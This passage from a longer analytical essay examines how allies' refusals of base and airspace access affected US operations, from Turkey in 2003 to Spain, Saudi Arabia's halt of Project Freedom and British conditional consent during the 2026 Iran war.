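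Rumsfeld's comparison also leaves out the Turkish soldiers, thousands of whom would have followed the 4th Infantry Division into Iraq under the deal. Kurdish officials had already predicted clashes. A northern front might have meant fewer insurgents in Mosul but a second conflict along the Turkish border. The division's absence may well have helped some of Saddam's men get away, but it is a weak explanation for the insurgency as a whole.

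### Whether Turkey had leverage

The Turkish government tried to use its position as leverage to get better terms, not to prevent the war. It believed that the Americans could not open a northern front without Turkey and that long negotiations would therefore improve the American offer. Yaşar Yakış, foreign minister during the talks, later called this a "very serious strategic mistake", because the delay gave Washington time to work on other plans.

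Those plans did not include another way to get a heavy division into northern Iraq before the war. PBS (2003) reported that, two days after the vote, Kuwait's defence minister offered to take the troops meant for Turkey, and the White House spokesman Ari Fleischer said the war would succeed whichever route the army took. Less than three weeks later, the United States invaded without a heavy division in the north.

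Some observers thought the Turkish vote encouraged undecided members of the Security Council to resist American pressure for a resolution authorising force. If so, the vote may have helped deny the United States a legal mandate, but Bush went to war without one.

Scholars disagree about whether the vote was soft balancing, meaning resistance to a stronger state by non-military means such as denying it the use of territory. Whatever the deputies intended, the refusal was not their government's strategy, since Gül and Erdoğan wanted the motion to pass. The deputies who stopped it made no demand that Washington could have met to win their votes.

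## Refusals during the Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, in a campaign the US government called Operation Epic Fury. Spain and Italy refused to support it from their bases, and France reportedly refused some overflights, but the bombing continued. In May Saudi Arabia refused to support a much smaller operation, an escort for ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and President Donald Trump paused it within two days. The same government made all these requests during the same war, but it had better substitutes for what the European allies refused than for what Saudi Arabia refused.

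### Spain closes its bases and airspace

American aircraft kept using the Spanish bases at Rota and Morón while the United States moved forces towards the Middle East, according to The Aviationist (2026). But after the bombing began, Spain barred the United States from using either base to support it. *America's Gulf Bases Are No Longer Shields* (Rasheed and Al Hasan, 2026) reports that fifteen American aircraft then left southern Spain. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told parliament that Spain had rejected every flight plan connected with operations in Iran, including those of refuelling aircraft.

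On 30 March Defence Minister Margarita Robles said that Spain did not authorise the use of its airspace for the war either. Kington (2026), in *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover*, describes this as a further step, while The Aviationist describes it as confirmation of a policy already in force. The
second account fits Sánchez's statement better, because if Spain had been rejecting all flight plans for the war, it had already closed its airspace to those flights.

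The ban covered only the war. American aircraft could still fly through Spain on other business, and any aircraft could enter Spanish airspace in an emergency. C-17 transport planes fly to the Middle East every day even in peacetime, so it is unclear how Spain could tell which were carrying supplies for the war. Spanish air traffic controllers kept guiding American bombers because the zone they manage extends far beyond Spanish airspace, and Spain has no right to close the part outside it.

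Spain could not close the Strait of Gibraltar, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea protects passage through it by air as well as by ship, even within 12 nautical miles of the coast. B-2 crews flying from Missouri to attack Iran flew through the strait while talking to Spanish controllers.

Before the refusal, the Americans reportedly considered basing bombers at Morón, from which the bombers could have flown a fairly simple route down the middle of the Mediterranean. They put B-52 and B-1B bombers at Fairford in England instead, with British consent. The Aviationist estimates that this added many hours to each flight. The bombers either crossed France or went out over the Atlantic past Portugal, much as the F-111s had done in 1986. Portugal kept Lajes open to tankers, jamming aircraft and radar planes on their way to the Middle East.

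The burden on the United States was therefore similar to that of the 1986 refusals, except that it recurred on every bomber flight from England instead of occurring once. Fairford also had some advantages over an improvised base in Spain, including a nearby ammunition depot. There is no good evidence that Spain's refusal reduced the bombing.

### Italy and France

Italy refused much less than Spain did. In late March it refused to let American aircraft stop at Sigonella on their way from the United States to the Middle East. An Italian government source told Kington that the request came too late for parliament to authorise the stop.

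Sigonella stayed open for everything the agreements covered. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's office said that Italy examined requests case by case and had no friction with Washington. She had reasons to refuse quietly. She was close to Trump, but most Italian voters opposed the war, and she had called the attack on Iran "outside the perimeter of international law".

Kington does not report where the aircraft went instead. Losing one stop probably mattered little to an air force that can refuel its planes in flight and had other bases in Europe. Washington could also have asked earlier the next time, but Meloni would then have had to put an unpopular war to a vote, a debate both governments had avoided because there was too little time for it.

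France's refusals are harder to establish. Reports in March described a French ban on overflights by aircraft carrying arms for the war. Yet The Aviationist found that bombers from Fairford were crossing France, and the flight-tracking service Flightradar24 showed a B-1B heading south over the country on 13 March. France may have changed its policy after that date, or it may have stopped cargo planes but not bombers, though that would be odd. On this evidence, France, unlike Spain, had not closed its airspace to the war in mid-March. If it later stopped the bombers too, they could still use the Atlantic route.

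### What the Gulf states said and what they allowed

The Gulf states are much closer to Iran, and the United States depends on them more. It has formal bases in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, and agreements to use military facilities in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Oman, according to the Middle East Institute.

Before the war, several of these states announced that the United States could not attack Iran from their territory. Bo Ram Kwon, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, writes in *When Refusal Doesn’t Matter* (2026) that Saudi Arabia assured Iran of this directly in mid-January, and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman repeated the assurance. Iran had warned that it would treat any base hosting offensive American forces as a target. Gulf governments feared for their infrastructure, especially the desalination plants that supply their drinking water.

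During the war, Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia became a hub for American tankers and E-3 radar planes, which direct other aircraft. Fighters needed both to reach targets deep inside Iran. Kwon argues that the United States got around the Saudi refusal by classifying the tankers and E-3s as defensive or logistical.

American officials gave NBC News a simpler explanation. According to Ynetnews' *Project Freedom halted after Saudi Arabia suspended US use*, which summarises NBC's report, the Saudis had let American aircraft support the war from the base and aircraft from neighbouring countries cross their airspace. If so, the United States had no wartime refusal to get around. Kwon acknowledges that nobody outside the governments knows what the Gulf states told Washington in private. Saudi Arabia may have privately given the United States a narrower promise than the one it made publicly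 to Iran.

The public promise is consistent with this only if refuelling a bomber does not count as attacking Iran. The host's view settled that question. Spain had decided that refuelling did count, so the Americans moved their tankers out, while Saudi Arabia apparently decided that it did not, and the tankers there stayed.

Iran did not accept the distinction. On 27 March it attacked Prince Sultan Air Base, destroying an E-3 radar plane and injuring several Americans, according to The New Arab's *Did Saudi Arabia force Trump to suspend 'Project Freedom'* (2026). The Aviationist reports that the attack also damaged several refuelling tankers.

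Other Gulf states moved away from their pre-war positions after Iran attacked them. The UAE dropped its neutrality after missiles hit Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and it urged other Arab states to act with the United States and Israel. Kuwait said it was only protecting its sovereignty, but it worked with US Central Command. Qatar, which shares gas fields with Iran, kept looking for a way to end the war.

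A state that refuses to cooperate to avoid being attacked has less reason to refuse once the attacks have started. This may explain why the Gulf states' pre-war statements were a poor guide to what they did in March. The ceasefire in April gave them more reason to refuse again, since they could once more hope to avoid attack.

### Project Freedom

Iran kept blocking the Strait of Hormuz after the ceasefire. About a fifth of the world's oil had passed through it before the war, and many ships had been stuck there for weeks. The United States was blockading Iran's ports in turn. Trump was impatient with the stalemate, according to Axios' *He wants action* (2026). On 30 April aides showed him a plan to send warships through the strait and open it by force, but at the last minute he chose a more cautious option.

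Under the plan, which Trump called Project Freedom, the US Navy would guide stranded merchant ships out of the Gulf while aircraft protected them. NDTV's *US Unveiled Plan To Reopen Hormuz Hours Before Trump Shelved It* lists destroyers, aircraft, drones and 15,000 troops among the forces assigned. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that two American-flagged ships had passed through the strait as part of the operation. It was preparing to move several more when Trump stopped the operation.

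The main events took less than a week:

| Date in May 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 3 | Trump announces Project Freedom on social media |
| Monday 4 | The operation begins |
| Tuesday 5, evening | Trump announces a pause |
| Wednesday 6 | NBC reports that Saudi Arabia had refused the use of Prince Sultan and its airspace |
| Thursday 7 | The Wall Street Journal reports that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait have lifted their restrictions |
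| Friday 8 | Saudi sources confirm to AFP that there had been a ban |

The consultancy RANE (2026) gives 3 May for the launch and 6 May for the end. It seems to have counted from the announcement, and Tuesday evening in Washington was already Wednesday in the Gulf. Mediaite's *Trump Reportedly Backed Off Hormuz Plan After Angry Response From Allies* puts the announcement on Sunday, the start on Monday and the pause on Tuesday evening. This fits the length of 36 hours that most reports give, since 36 hours before Tuesday evening is Monday morning.

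Two American officials told NBC that the announcement had surprised and angered the Saudi leadership, which then told Washington that American aircraft could not fly from Prince Sultan or cross Saudi airspace to support the operation. Trump telephoned the crown prince but did not persuade him to reverse the decision. The officials said Trump then halted the operation to regain access. The White House insisted that it had briefed its regional allies in advance, though a Middle Eastern diplomat said that Washington had coordinated with Oman only after the announcement.

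Saudi sources gave conflicting accounts. In an AFP report carried by Dawn, a source close to the Saudi government denied that Riyadh's intervention had led to the pause and said that the United States still had regular access to Saudi bases and airspace. But on 8 May AFP's *Saudi banned US use of bases, airspace for Hormuz operation* (2026) cited two Saudi sources who confirmed a ban. They said that it applied only to Project Freedom and that American access for other purposes would continue. Both accounts describe continuing access, so the ban was probably limited to the escorts. One of the sources said that Saudi Arabia opposed the operation because it "would just escalate the situation and would not work".

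Kuwait seems to have joined Saudi Arabia in the refusal. Officials cited by NBC described Kuwait as essential for overflight, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had imposed restrictions too. TRT World's *US weighs reviving Hormuz 'Project Freedom'* relays the Journal's report of 7 May, which cited American and Saudi officials as saying that both countries had lifted their restrictions. The Journal's later account, summarised in The News International's *Trump’s Hormuz operation sparks the biggest rift in US-Saudi relations in years* (2026), also says that both countries blocked the operation. The evidence for Kuwait's part is good but comes from unnamed officials of other governments.

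The restrictions therefore lasted about four days at most. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Hormuz Operation Could Resume This Week* mentions another call between Trump and the crown prince and reports that the escorts might restart within days. Weeks later, officials told the Journal that Riyadh had backed down because the White House threatened to withhold missile interceptors.

### Why there was no quick substitute

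The United States could send bombers around Spain, but aircraft based west of the Persian Gulf had few ways to reach the Gulf. An aircraft coming from Jordan or the Mediterranean has to cross Saudi Arabia, Kuwait or Iraq. If Saudi Arabia and Kuwait both refuse, the only way through is over Iraq's short coast between Kuwait and Iran. An American official told NBC that in some cases there was effectively no alternative.

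bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* (2026) sets out which states mattered for what. The United States depended on Saudi Arabia and Jordan for bases, on Kuwait for overflight, and on Oman for overflight and naval supplies. Prince Sultan is inland, southeast of Riyadh, so the aircraft there could not go anywhere without Saudi airspace.

An escort is also harder to run from a distance than a raid. In 1986 the bomber crews could arrive late and tired, drop their bombs and go home. Aircraft protecting ships have to stay overhead for as long as the ships are in danger, and a longer flight to the strait leaves them less time above it. They also need tankers and surveillance planes to support them.

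The United States had some alternatives. Two carrier strike groups were in the region, and their aircraft could have approached from the Arabian Sea. The UAE lies next to the strait and wanted tougher action against Iran. But carrier fighters that patrol for long periods often depend on large land-based tankers, and Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia denied U.S. use of airbases for Project Freedom* (2026) reports that Iran fired missiles at the UAE during the operation. With a few weeks to prepare, American planners might have built an escort around carriers and Emirati bases, but they had only hours because Trump announced the operation the day before it began, apparently without securing Saudi consent.

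### Why Trump paused the operation

Trump gave a different reason for the pause, writing that he was acting on "the request of Pakistan and other countries" to see whether the United States and Iran could complete an agreement. Pakistan was mediating between them.

Some evidence supports this. According to bne IntelliNews, Axios reported the day after the pause that the White House believed it was closer than ever to a one-page, 14-point memorandum with Iran. The two governments reached a memorandum in June. Trump also kept the blockade of Iran's ports in place, which would make sense if he wanted to maintain some pressure during the talks. NDTV suggests he wanted to avoid another flare-up.

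But a refusal from Riyadh, followed by a failed telephone call, fits the timing of his abrupt change of mind better than progress in the talks does. Senior officials spent much of Tuesday promoting the operation at the Pentagon and the White House, and the military was preparing to move more ships. If the talks were the only reason for the pause, those officials either did not know about the progress or chose to promote an operation that was about to stop.

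The officials who blamed Riyadh may have wanted an excuse, since Central Command could point to only two ships that Project Freedom had moved. Saudi sources confirmed the ban to AFP, but not that it had caused the pause. However, the Journal gave the same explanation nearly two months later. The Jerusalem Post's summary of that reporting, *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*, says the dispute forced the administration to abort the mission. If the White House threatened to hold back interceptors, as the Journal reported, it must have cared a great deal about the access it had lost.

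Trump's explanation is compatible with the Saudi one. "Other countries" could easily include Saudi Arabia, which strongly supported Pakistan's mediation. The crown prince had also told Trump to reconsider because the escorts would antagonise Iran.

The best evidence that the talks mattered is that the operation apparently did not restart in the weeks between 7 May and the memorandum, even though Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had lifted their restrictions. The refusal probably made Trump stop the operation on Tuesday, but the prospect of an agreement is the likelier reason he did not resume it.

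### From June to the end of November

In July, American strikes and Iranian retaliation against American allies left the June agreement "in tatters", as PBS News put it, and Trump said the United States was "taking over the strait".

Trump then proposed to charge merchant ships for American protection in the Strait of Hormuz, but dropped the idea a day later. Gulf News' *Gulf allies championed freedom of navigation as Trump dropped Hormuz tolls* attributes the reversal to strong objections from Gulf governments, though the newspaper is published in Dubai and may overstate their influence. PBS reports that Trump spoke of "MASSIVE" investments, so he may have seen dropping the charge as a trade for them. In either case, no government seems to have needed to close a base to change his mind.

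By October American forces were escorting ships through Hormuz again. On 22 October Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to strike American bases across the Middle East if the escorts continued, according to Gulf News' *What UAE residents need to know today, October 22*. In November tankers were using an American-protected route close to the coast of Oman. They sailed at night with their radio location systems and mobile phones switched off, transferred their oil to other tankers in the Gulf of Oman and went back for more, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Saudi-backed forces launch a major attack on Houthi rebels in Yemen* (2026).

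Saudi Arabia's refusal did not prevent American escorts in the longer run. It is unclear whether aircraft from Saudi bases protected the later ones. By October, staying out of the escorts could no longer keep Saudi Arabia out of the fighting, because the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, were attacking it almost every day and had shut Riyadh's main airport.

Gulf governments could still influence Trump by other means. Reuters' *Trump tells advisers he may hold off on Iran attacks* (2026) reported on 14 November that, after Saudi Arabia and Turkey advised against strikes, he might hold off on attacking Iran unless it provoked him again. Three days later American forces hit a missile launch site on Iran's Qeshm Island in what a US official called self-defence. Gulf News' *US/Israel-Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran responded by firing on the Ali Al-Salem air base in Kuwait.

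Both governments were also looking for substitutes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, General Kenneth McKenzie, a former head of Central Command, argued in July that the United States should consider basing forces in Israel, which is farther from Iran and, in his view, would put the fewest restrictions on access, basing and overflight. Egypt and western Saudi Arabia are also farther from Iran, but they have weaker air defences and would restrict American forces more. Gulf News' *UAE residents' updates* reports that Pakistan was sending troops at the end of November to strengthen Saudi Arabia's defences.

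Substitute bases can also become dangerous. In November, American aircraft left a second British base because of a threat from Iran, according to Reuters' *US aircraft evacuated from second UK base due to Iran threat* (2026). Iran could apparently make the United States move aircraft even where the host had agreed to have them. At the end of the month, the Iranian army's commander still said that the strait would stay closed until the United States met Iran's demands.

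### Does refusal no longer matter?

Kwon argues that the opening weeks of the war disproved the idea that an ally can stop "an American war in motion" by refusing access to its bases. She writes that the hosts' public reluctance became irrelevant once American forces were in place in the Gulf. Her article appeared on 19 May, two weeks after Trump paused Project Freedom, but does not discuss the pause.

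Project Freedom is difficult to reconcile with her argument. American fighters, tankers and air defences were already at Prince Sultan and had been supporting the war from there. If having forces in place made consent irrelevant, the United States could have used them to protect the ships without Saudi permission. According to the officials, Trump instead halted the operation to get that permission back.

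Spain's refusal doesn't support Kwon's argument either. It had little effect on the war, but the Americans respected it and moved their tankers elsewhere, which they could do because they had the bases at Fairford and Lajes. Kwon tends not to distinguish a refusal that the United States can work around from one that it ignores.

In her defence, Project Freedom was not a war in motion. It began during a ceasefire, the Pentagon described it as separate from Epic Fury, and Trump could drop it without losing a battle. Saudi Arabia would have tested her claim better by grounding the tankers in March, when American fighters over Iran relied on them for fuel, but it is not known to have tried. Its refusal in May also lasted only a few days. An ally that needs American interceptors to shoot down Iranian missiles may be able to stop an operation only briefly.

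Kwon's other evidence comes from South Korea. In 2025 the US Army moved two Patriot air-defence batteries and about 500 soldiers from there to the Middle East, and after the war began it moved more Patriot equipment over Seoul's objections. President Lee Jae-myung admitted that "we cannot fully push through our position". But the United States was removing its own weapons, and a host that cannot keep American forces from leaving may still be able to stop them from fighting a war from its bases.

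She also recommends that Seoul agree with Washington in advance on what support it will provide. Under her proposal, Seoul would let American tankers fly defensive missions after consultation, require notice to the National Assembly for offensive ones, and be able to opt out of providing intelligence for American attacks. These limits would be useful only if Washington respected them in a crisis, so Kwon must believe that an ally's consent still matters, at least if the ally sets its terms before the war starts.

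## British consent with conditions attached

Britain gave the United States conditional consent, meaning permission limited to stated purposes, for the Libya raid of 1986 and during the Iran war of 2026. Conditional consent resembles oversight more than refusal does, because the host tries to control the operation instead of staying out of it. To enforce its conditions, the host has to know what American aircraft are attacking and be willing to stop them if they exceed what it permitted.

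### Thatcher's terms in 1986

In private letters, Thatcher urged Reagan not to bomb Libya and warned of a "cycle of revenge and counter-revenge", according to The Times' *Thatcher warned US of reprisals years before Lockerbie bombing* (2019).

Thatcher (1986) set out the terms of her eventual consent in a letter to the opposition politician David Owen a week after the raid. She wrote that she had agreed to American aircraft flying from Britain if they acted in self-defence and attacked specific targets "demonstrably involved" in carrying out or supporting terrorism. She had reserved Britain's position on any further action that was more general or less clearly directed against terrorism.

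The two governments discussed the targets as well as the principle of British consent. Thatcher reminded Owen that Foreign Secretary Geoffrey Howe had told MPs the conditions for American targeting were clear and explicit. Reagan's letter thanking her for her decision also covered targets, which suggests she knew something about them before the bombers took off.

It isn't clear that Thatcher's terms removed any target from the target list. Half the F-111s that reached Tripoli went to attack the barracks compound where Gaddafi lived. The Labour MP Tony Banks asked Thatcher whether the Americans had made clear that eliminating Gaddafi and his headquarters was a main objective, and she referred him to an earlier answer (Hansard (1986)). A headquarters that directs terrorism would fit her wording, but so would many other targets in a state that sponsors terrorism.

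Her insistence on self-defence may have influenced how Washington justified the raid. In a letter to the United Nations that did not mention the British bases, the United States said it had exercised its right of self-defence against a continuing pattern of Libyan attacks (Hansard (1986)). Reagan made the same claim in his report to Congress, quoted by the Reiss Center on Law and Security, but also called the raid a "preemptive strike" meant to deter terrorism. Washington would probably have claimed self-defence anyway, since it had no Security Council resolution authorising force.

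The limit on further action was probably the more useful condition. The raid lasted about half an hour, and a broader attack from British bases would have required another British decision. Washington never asked for one, so Thatcher never learned whether it would respect her terms under pressure.

### From refusal to "defensive" strikes

In February 2026 Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government reportedly refused to let American bombers attack Iran from Fairford or from Diego Garcia, a joint base on a British-controlled island in the Indian Ocean. The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role* attributes the refusal partly to legal concerns and partly to a dispute with Trump over the island's future. The legal risk was considerable because, as Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* explains, a state commits aggression itself if it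 lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression.

The United States and Israel started the war without using British bases. On 1 March, the second day of the war, Starmer accepted a new American request to use them for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots or launchers, as he explained in *PM statement on Iran* (2026). Gulf governments had asked for help, and an Iranian attack on a base in Bahrain had narrowly missed British personnel. Coast FM's *Starmer denies U-turn claims* reports that one of Starmer's allies told Sky News this was not a U-turn because the Americans had asked "a different question".

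The timing makes it doubtful that London changed its mind after Iran attacked a British base in Cyprus, although *Operation Epic Fury and the US military presence in Europe*, from the Polish research institute OSW, says it did. Starmer did not mention Cyprus when he announced the permission. A day later, in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), he said that a drone had struck the Akrotiri base overnight and that British officials believed Iran had launched it before his announcement. If they were right, the attack was not retaliation for Britain's consent.

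On 7 March the defence ministry confirmed that the Americans had begun using the bases, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Eighteen B-1B and B-52 bombers arrived at Fairford between 6 and 13 March, and bombing missions began on 10 March, according to *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against the use of the base for the war.

### How the permitted category widened

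British ministers described the permitted targets several times:

| Date in 2026 | Permitted targets | Whom the strikes were meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Missiles in storage depots or launchers | Gulf states, British nationals and other civilians |
| 20 March | Also missile sites and "capabilities" used against ships in the Strait of Hormuz | Merchant shipping as well |
| 22 July | The Hormuz targets again, under the existing agreement | Mainly shipping |

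Even the first version left unclear which targets counted as defensive. Human Rights Watch (2026) quotes Starmer as including "the infrastructure that sits behind" the launchers. According to Just Security, a launcher about to fire at a Gulf state is plainly a defensive target, while a missile factory, a depot or a command post can serve both defensive and offensive purposes. The government tried to narrow this in its legal summary by referring to facilities involved in attacks on regional allies. But a depot can hold missiles for many uses, and an attacker may not know which ones Iran intends to fire at its neighbours.

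On 20 March ministers "confirmed" that the agreement included operations to protect shipping, according to the text in Iran Watch's *Statement on the Conflict in the Middle East* (2026). This was in substance an extension of the agreement, since Starmer had not mentioned ships on 1 March, though the word "confirmed" suggests a clarification. Iran had meanwhile blocked the strait, and ministers cited the economic damage to Britain. The government later told the Commons that Iran had launched two missiles towards Diego Garcia earlier on 20 March, and that neither got close (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

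The extension to shipping had a weaker legal basis than the original permission. Drone Wars UK noted later in March that the government had published no legal case for it. Orakhelashvili (2026), in *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that*, adds that the Gulf states had to make the initial decision on collective self-defence. Britain told the United Nations on 9 March that at least three of them had done so, but ministers did not add shipping until eleven days later.

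British ministers relaxed the original limit, so the United States did not have to break it to attack these targets. A host is more likely to relax a limit when it wants the operation to succeed, and Britain wanted the strait open.

By July the truce had failed and American bombing had resumed. The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran* reports that Starmer met senior ministers and officials on 17 July, shortly before Andy Burnham replaced him. They agreed that the United States could keep using Fairford and Diego Garcia for "defensive" operations. i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran* (2026) says that Burnham endorsed the policy after a briefing. Cyprus Mail's *UK says armed forces ready to defend country* (2026) says only that officials told him London had recommitted to the agreement. In either case, Burnham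 kept a policy he could have reversed.

Britain kept one limit on which bases could be used, excluding Akrotiri. The wording about targets had changed little since March, but it probably covered more of the war in July because so much of the fighting that month was about the strait.

### Who checks the targets

On 2 March an MP asked Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper whether Britain would approve targets and monitor each strike, and whether it would suspend access if the Americans hit something other than a missile battery or missile store. According to Human Rights Watch, she replied that "longstanding operational arrangements for partners and allies" would apply. Her answer does not make clear whether Britain saw any targets.

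Al Carns, a defence minister, would not confirm that Britain could approve or refuse individual targets, and he ruled out publishing a list of American strikes from British territory, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases*. He cited operational security. In his April written answer, *USA* (2026), he said that Britain considered permissions case by case, depending on the nature and purpose of the activity. A "case" might mean a single mission or a series of them.

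Even if Britain can check missions before take-off, that may not be enough to control what they bomb. Drone Wars UK says that bombers from Fairford joined a pool of aircraft over Iraq in 2003, and controllers gave them targets in flight. If American commanders used the same method in 2026, a British officer at Fairford could have approved a take-off without knowing what the crew would bomb. British officers in coalition headquarters can hold a "red card" to stop British aircraft from attacking, but Drone Wars UK doubts that they could veto an American mission under American command.

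Britain would also need its own intelligence to check a mission afterwards. It would have to match each bomber to a strike, then establish what the target was and whether Iran had used it in the attacks that justified the permission. Drone Wars UK doubts that Britain has this intelligence. Outsiders have even less information, because most of the bombers flew without appearing on public flight trackers and the base put up screens around the aircraft. The group infers much of this from how American operations usually work, and Britain may have private arrangements that ministers would not describe. But Just Security, which found the British position legally coherent in principle, also doubted that London had enough control and awareness of American activity to maintain it.

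Neither Cooper nor Carns mentioned a breach or a penalty in their answers. This is only weak evidence that the Americans complied, because the government refused to discuss individual missions. In May an MP was still asking what safeguards applied to the strikes (UK Parliament (2026)).

A rule about the purpose of a strike also does little to prevent mistakes. On 28 February, an attack on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, reportedly killed 168 civilians. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry reportedly blamed outdated American targeting data. Human Rights Watch did not believe the attack involved a British base, but an American crew flying from Fairford could make the same error while trying to obey Britain's terms. To catch such an error, Britain would have to review the targeting data as well as the stated purpose of the strike.

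The conditions may still have restrained how the Americans used Fairford. RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026) reports that Christoph Bergs, an airpower researcher, expected a modest number of flights, mostly against long-range missile forces. The conditions would have restrained the wider war much less, because if bombers from Fairford destroy missile depots, aircraft from other bases are free to attack whatever Britain has excluded. Britain's own forces did not bomb the missile sites. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) notes that they defended the Gulf states only by trying to intercept missiles and drones.

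Thatcher's terms were easier to enforce, mainly because she was approving a single raid. The Americans had discussed targets with her government, and they needed the permission for only one night. Starmer approved a type of strike for a war of unknown length. To enforce his terms, his government would have had to keep checking targets and withdraw permission mid-campaign if it found a violation.

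Britain had shown in February that it was willing to refuse, and Starmer promised to keep the permission under review. Britain renewed it after a review in July. Ministers never said publicly what would make them withdraw consent, so American planners had no obvious reason to expect that they would lose the use of the base if they struck a doubtful target.

### What consent cost Britain

Iran rejected the distinction between defensive and offensive strikes. The National (2026) reported that after the extension in March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused Starmer of "putting British lives in danger". In July the Revolutionary Guards said that American bombers had attacked Iran from Fairford and that any base used for such attacks was a legitimate target. Limiting the permission gave Britain a legal argument for its conduct but apparently did not protect it from Iranian threats.

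On 27 September police arrested five men near Fairford after someone spotted three suspicious vans heading towards the base. They found fuel but no explosives, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Redeploys Bombers From UK Base at Center of Terror Plot* (2026). Police released the five on bail and later made further arrests. World Israel News' *US evacuates military aircraft from second British base following Iranian threat* (2026) reports that on 27 October police announced charges against two men under the National Security Act, one for assisting a foreign intelligence service and the other over activity at a prohibited military site.

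Burnham said Iran had probably coordinated the activity at Fairford. Tehran denied involvement, and in early October Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said Britain had not formally attributed the activity. The charges do not establish that the men planned to attack the bombers or that Iran directed them.

The American departures are better documented than the reasons for them:

| Base | Confirmed or visible in tracking data | Reported from unnamed officials |
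|---|---|---|
| Fairford, early October | All the bombers returned to the United States | New threats of a plot linked to Iran made the withdrawal urgent |
| Mildenhall, 9 November | Nine or ten tankers and three Osprey aircraft left | A new Iranian threat prompted the move |

A Pentagon official confirmed the Fairford withdrawal to Bloomberg, while the New York Times reported the new threats. *US removes bombers from UK base at centre of suspected Iranian plot* (Herbst-Bayliss and Young, 2026) dates the removal to a week after the first arrests, which makes a security motive likely. Britain could still withdraw its permission after that, but doing so would not have grounded any bombers at Fairford because none were left there.

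Mildenhall, in eastern England, hosts the only American refuelling wing permanently based in Europe, according to AP's *US Air Force evacuates tankers from base in England* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that two of its tankers diverted to Germany after officials learned of a threat, and that others left later that day. American spokesmen said only that aircraft rotate for various reasons. IBTimes UK's *US Moves 12 Aircraft From RAF Mildenhall* found no established link between the departures and the Fairford case.

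A planned reduction would not explain the diversions, although the Air Force may have needed fewer tankers in England because Trump said on the same day that the war was "effectively over". An American official separately confirmed extra security measures at Mildenhall and nearby Lakenheath. Most of the tankers went to Germany and Spain. Spain had banned only flights for the war, so it could accept them without changing its policy.

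## When a refusal changes American action, and what it costs the ally

Most of the refusals described so far made an American operation longer or more expensive without stopping it. Saudi Arabia's refusal in May 2026 stopped one, at least for a while. Whether Washington gives way depends on what alternatives it has. An ally deciding whether to refuse also has to consider how Washington might retaliate.

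### Are refusals an attempt to balance American power?

After the invasion of Iraq, scholars debated whether the states that had obstructed it were trying to contain the United States. Pape (2005) argued in *Soft Balancing against the United States* that they were, and that major powers had begun to use international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without directly challenging American military strength.

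Territorial denial is one of the methods of soft balancing Pape described. A strong state often needs a third country's territory to assemble ground forces or to send aircraft and ships through. If that country refuses, the strong state faces harder logistics or has to fight with air and sea power alone, so it brings less force against its opponent. Pape warned that soft balancing could lead to open military balancing if the Bush administration kept up its aggressive unilateral policies.

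Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, accepted that other states sometimes get in Washington's way but denied that this amounts to balancing. In their view, an action counts as soft balancing only if the state would not have taken it against a less powerful United States. The other explanations they considered were economic interest, regional security concerns, disputes over a particular policy, and domestic political incentives. They compared these with soft balancing in four prominent cases, including opposition to the Iraq war, and found no evidence for soft balancing in any of them. They pointed out that allies had obstructed Washington throughout the Cold War. France left NATO's military command in the 1960s without becoming a rival of the United States.

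The refusals of 1986, 2003 and 2026 fit their explanations better than Pape's. In Turkey, domestic politics defeated a motion that the government wanted to pass. Saudi Arabia had a regional security concern, since it thought the escorts would provoke Iran. Spain objected to the war itself. All three would have had much the same reasons to refuse a weaker United States. A government trying to balance American power would also be unlikely to welcome a sixth American destroyer, as Spain officially did at Rota on 15 October 2026, with its defence minister at the ceremony (Europa Press, *Rota da bienvenida al sexto destructor de la US Navy desplegado*, 2026).

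Pape's account describes the effects of a refusal better than the motives behind it. The Turkish vote left the United States with a lighter force in northern Iraq, whatever the deputies intended.

An ally's motive for refusing still affects its leverage. If the ally objects to a particular plan, Washington has a reason to change the plan, because the ally will then cooperate again. The same concession would give an ally no reason to stop refusing if it objected to American power in general. Refusals are therefore more useful as leverage if Brooks and Wohlforth are right that allies refuse because they object to particular plans.

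### How often allies refuse

The best data come from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. *Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, 2016) lists 1,126 formal American requests between 1945 and 2013 to use another country's territory or airspace for a particular operation. It leaves out routine exercises and invasions of the country concerned, and codes each response as granted, restricted or denied. A government that changed its mind appears more than once. Greece, for example, has three entries for the American intervention in Lebanon in 1958, because it first allowed flights, then stopped them, then allowed some again.

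| Type of operation | Requests | Granted in full | Restricted | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited punitive strikes | 33 | 18 (55%) | 4 (12%) | 11 (33%) |
| Major combat operations | 124 | 96 (77%) | 18 (15%) | 10 (8%) |
| All operations | 1,126 | 1,014 (90%) | 57 (5%) | 55 (5%) |

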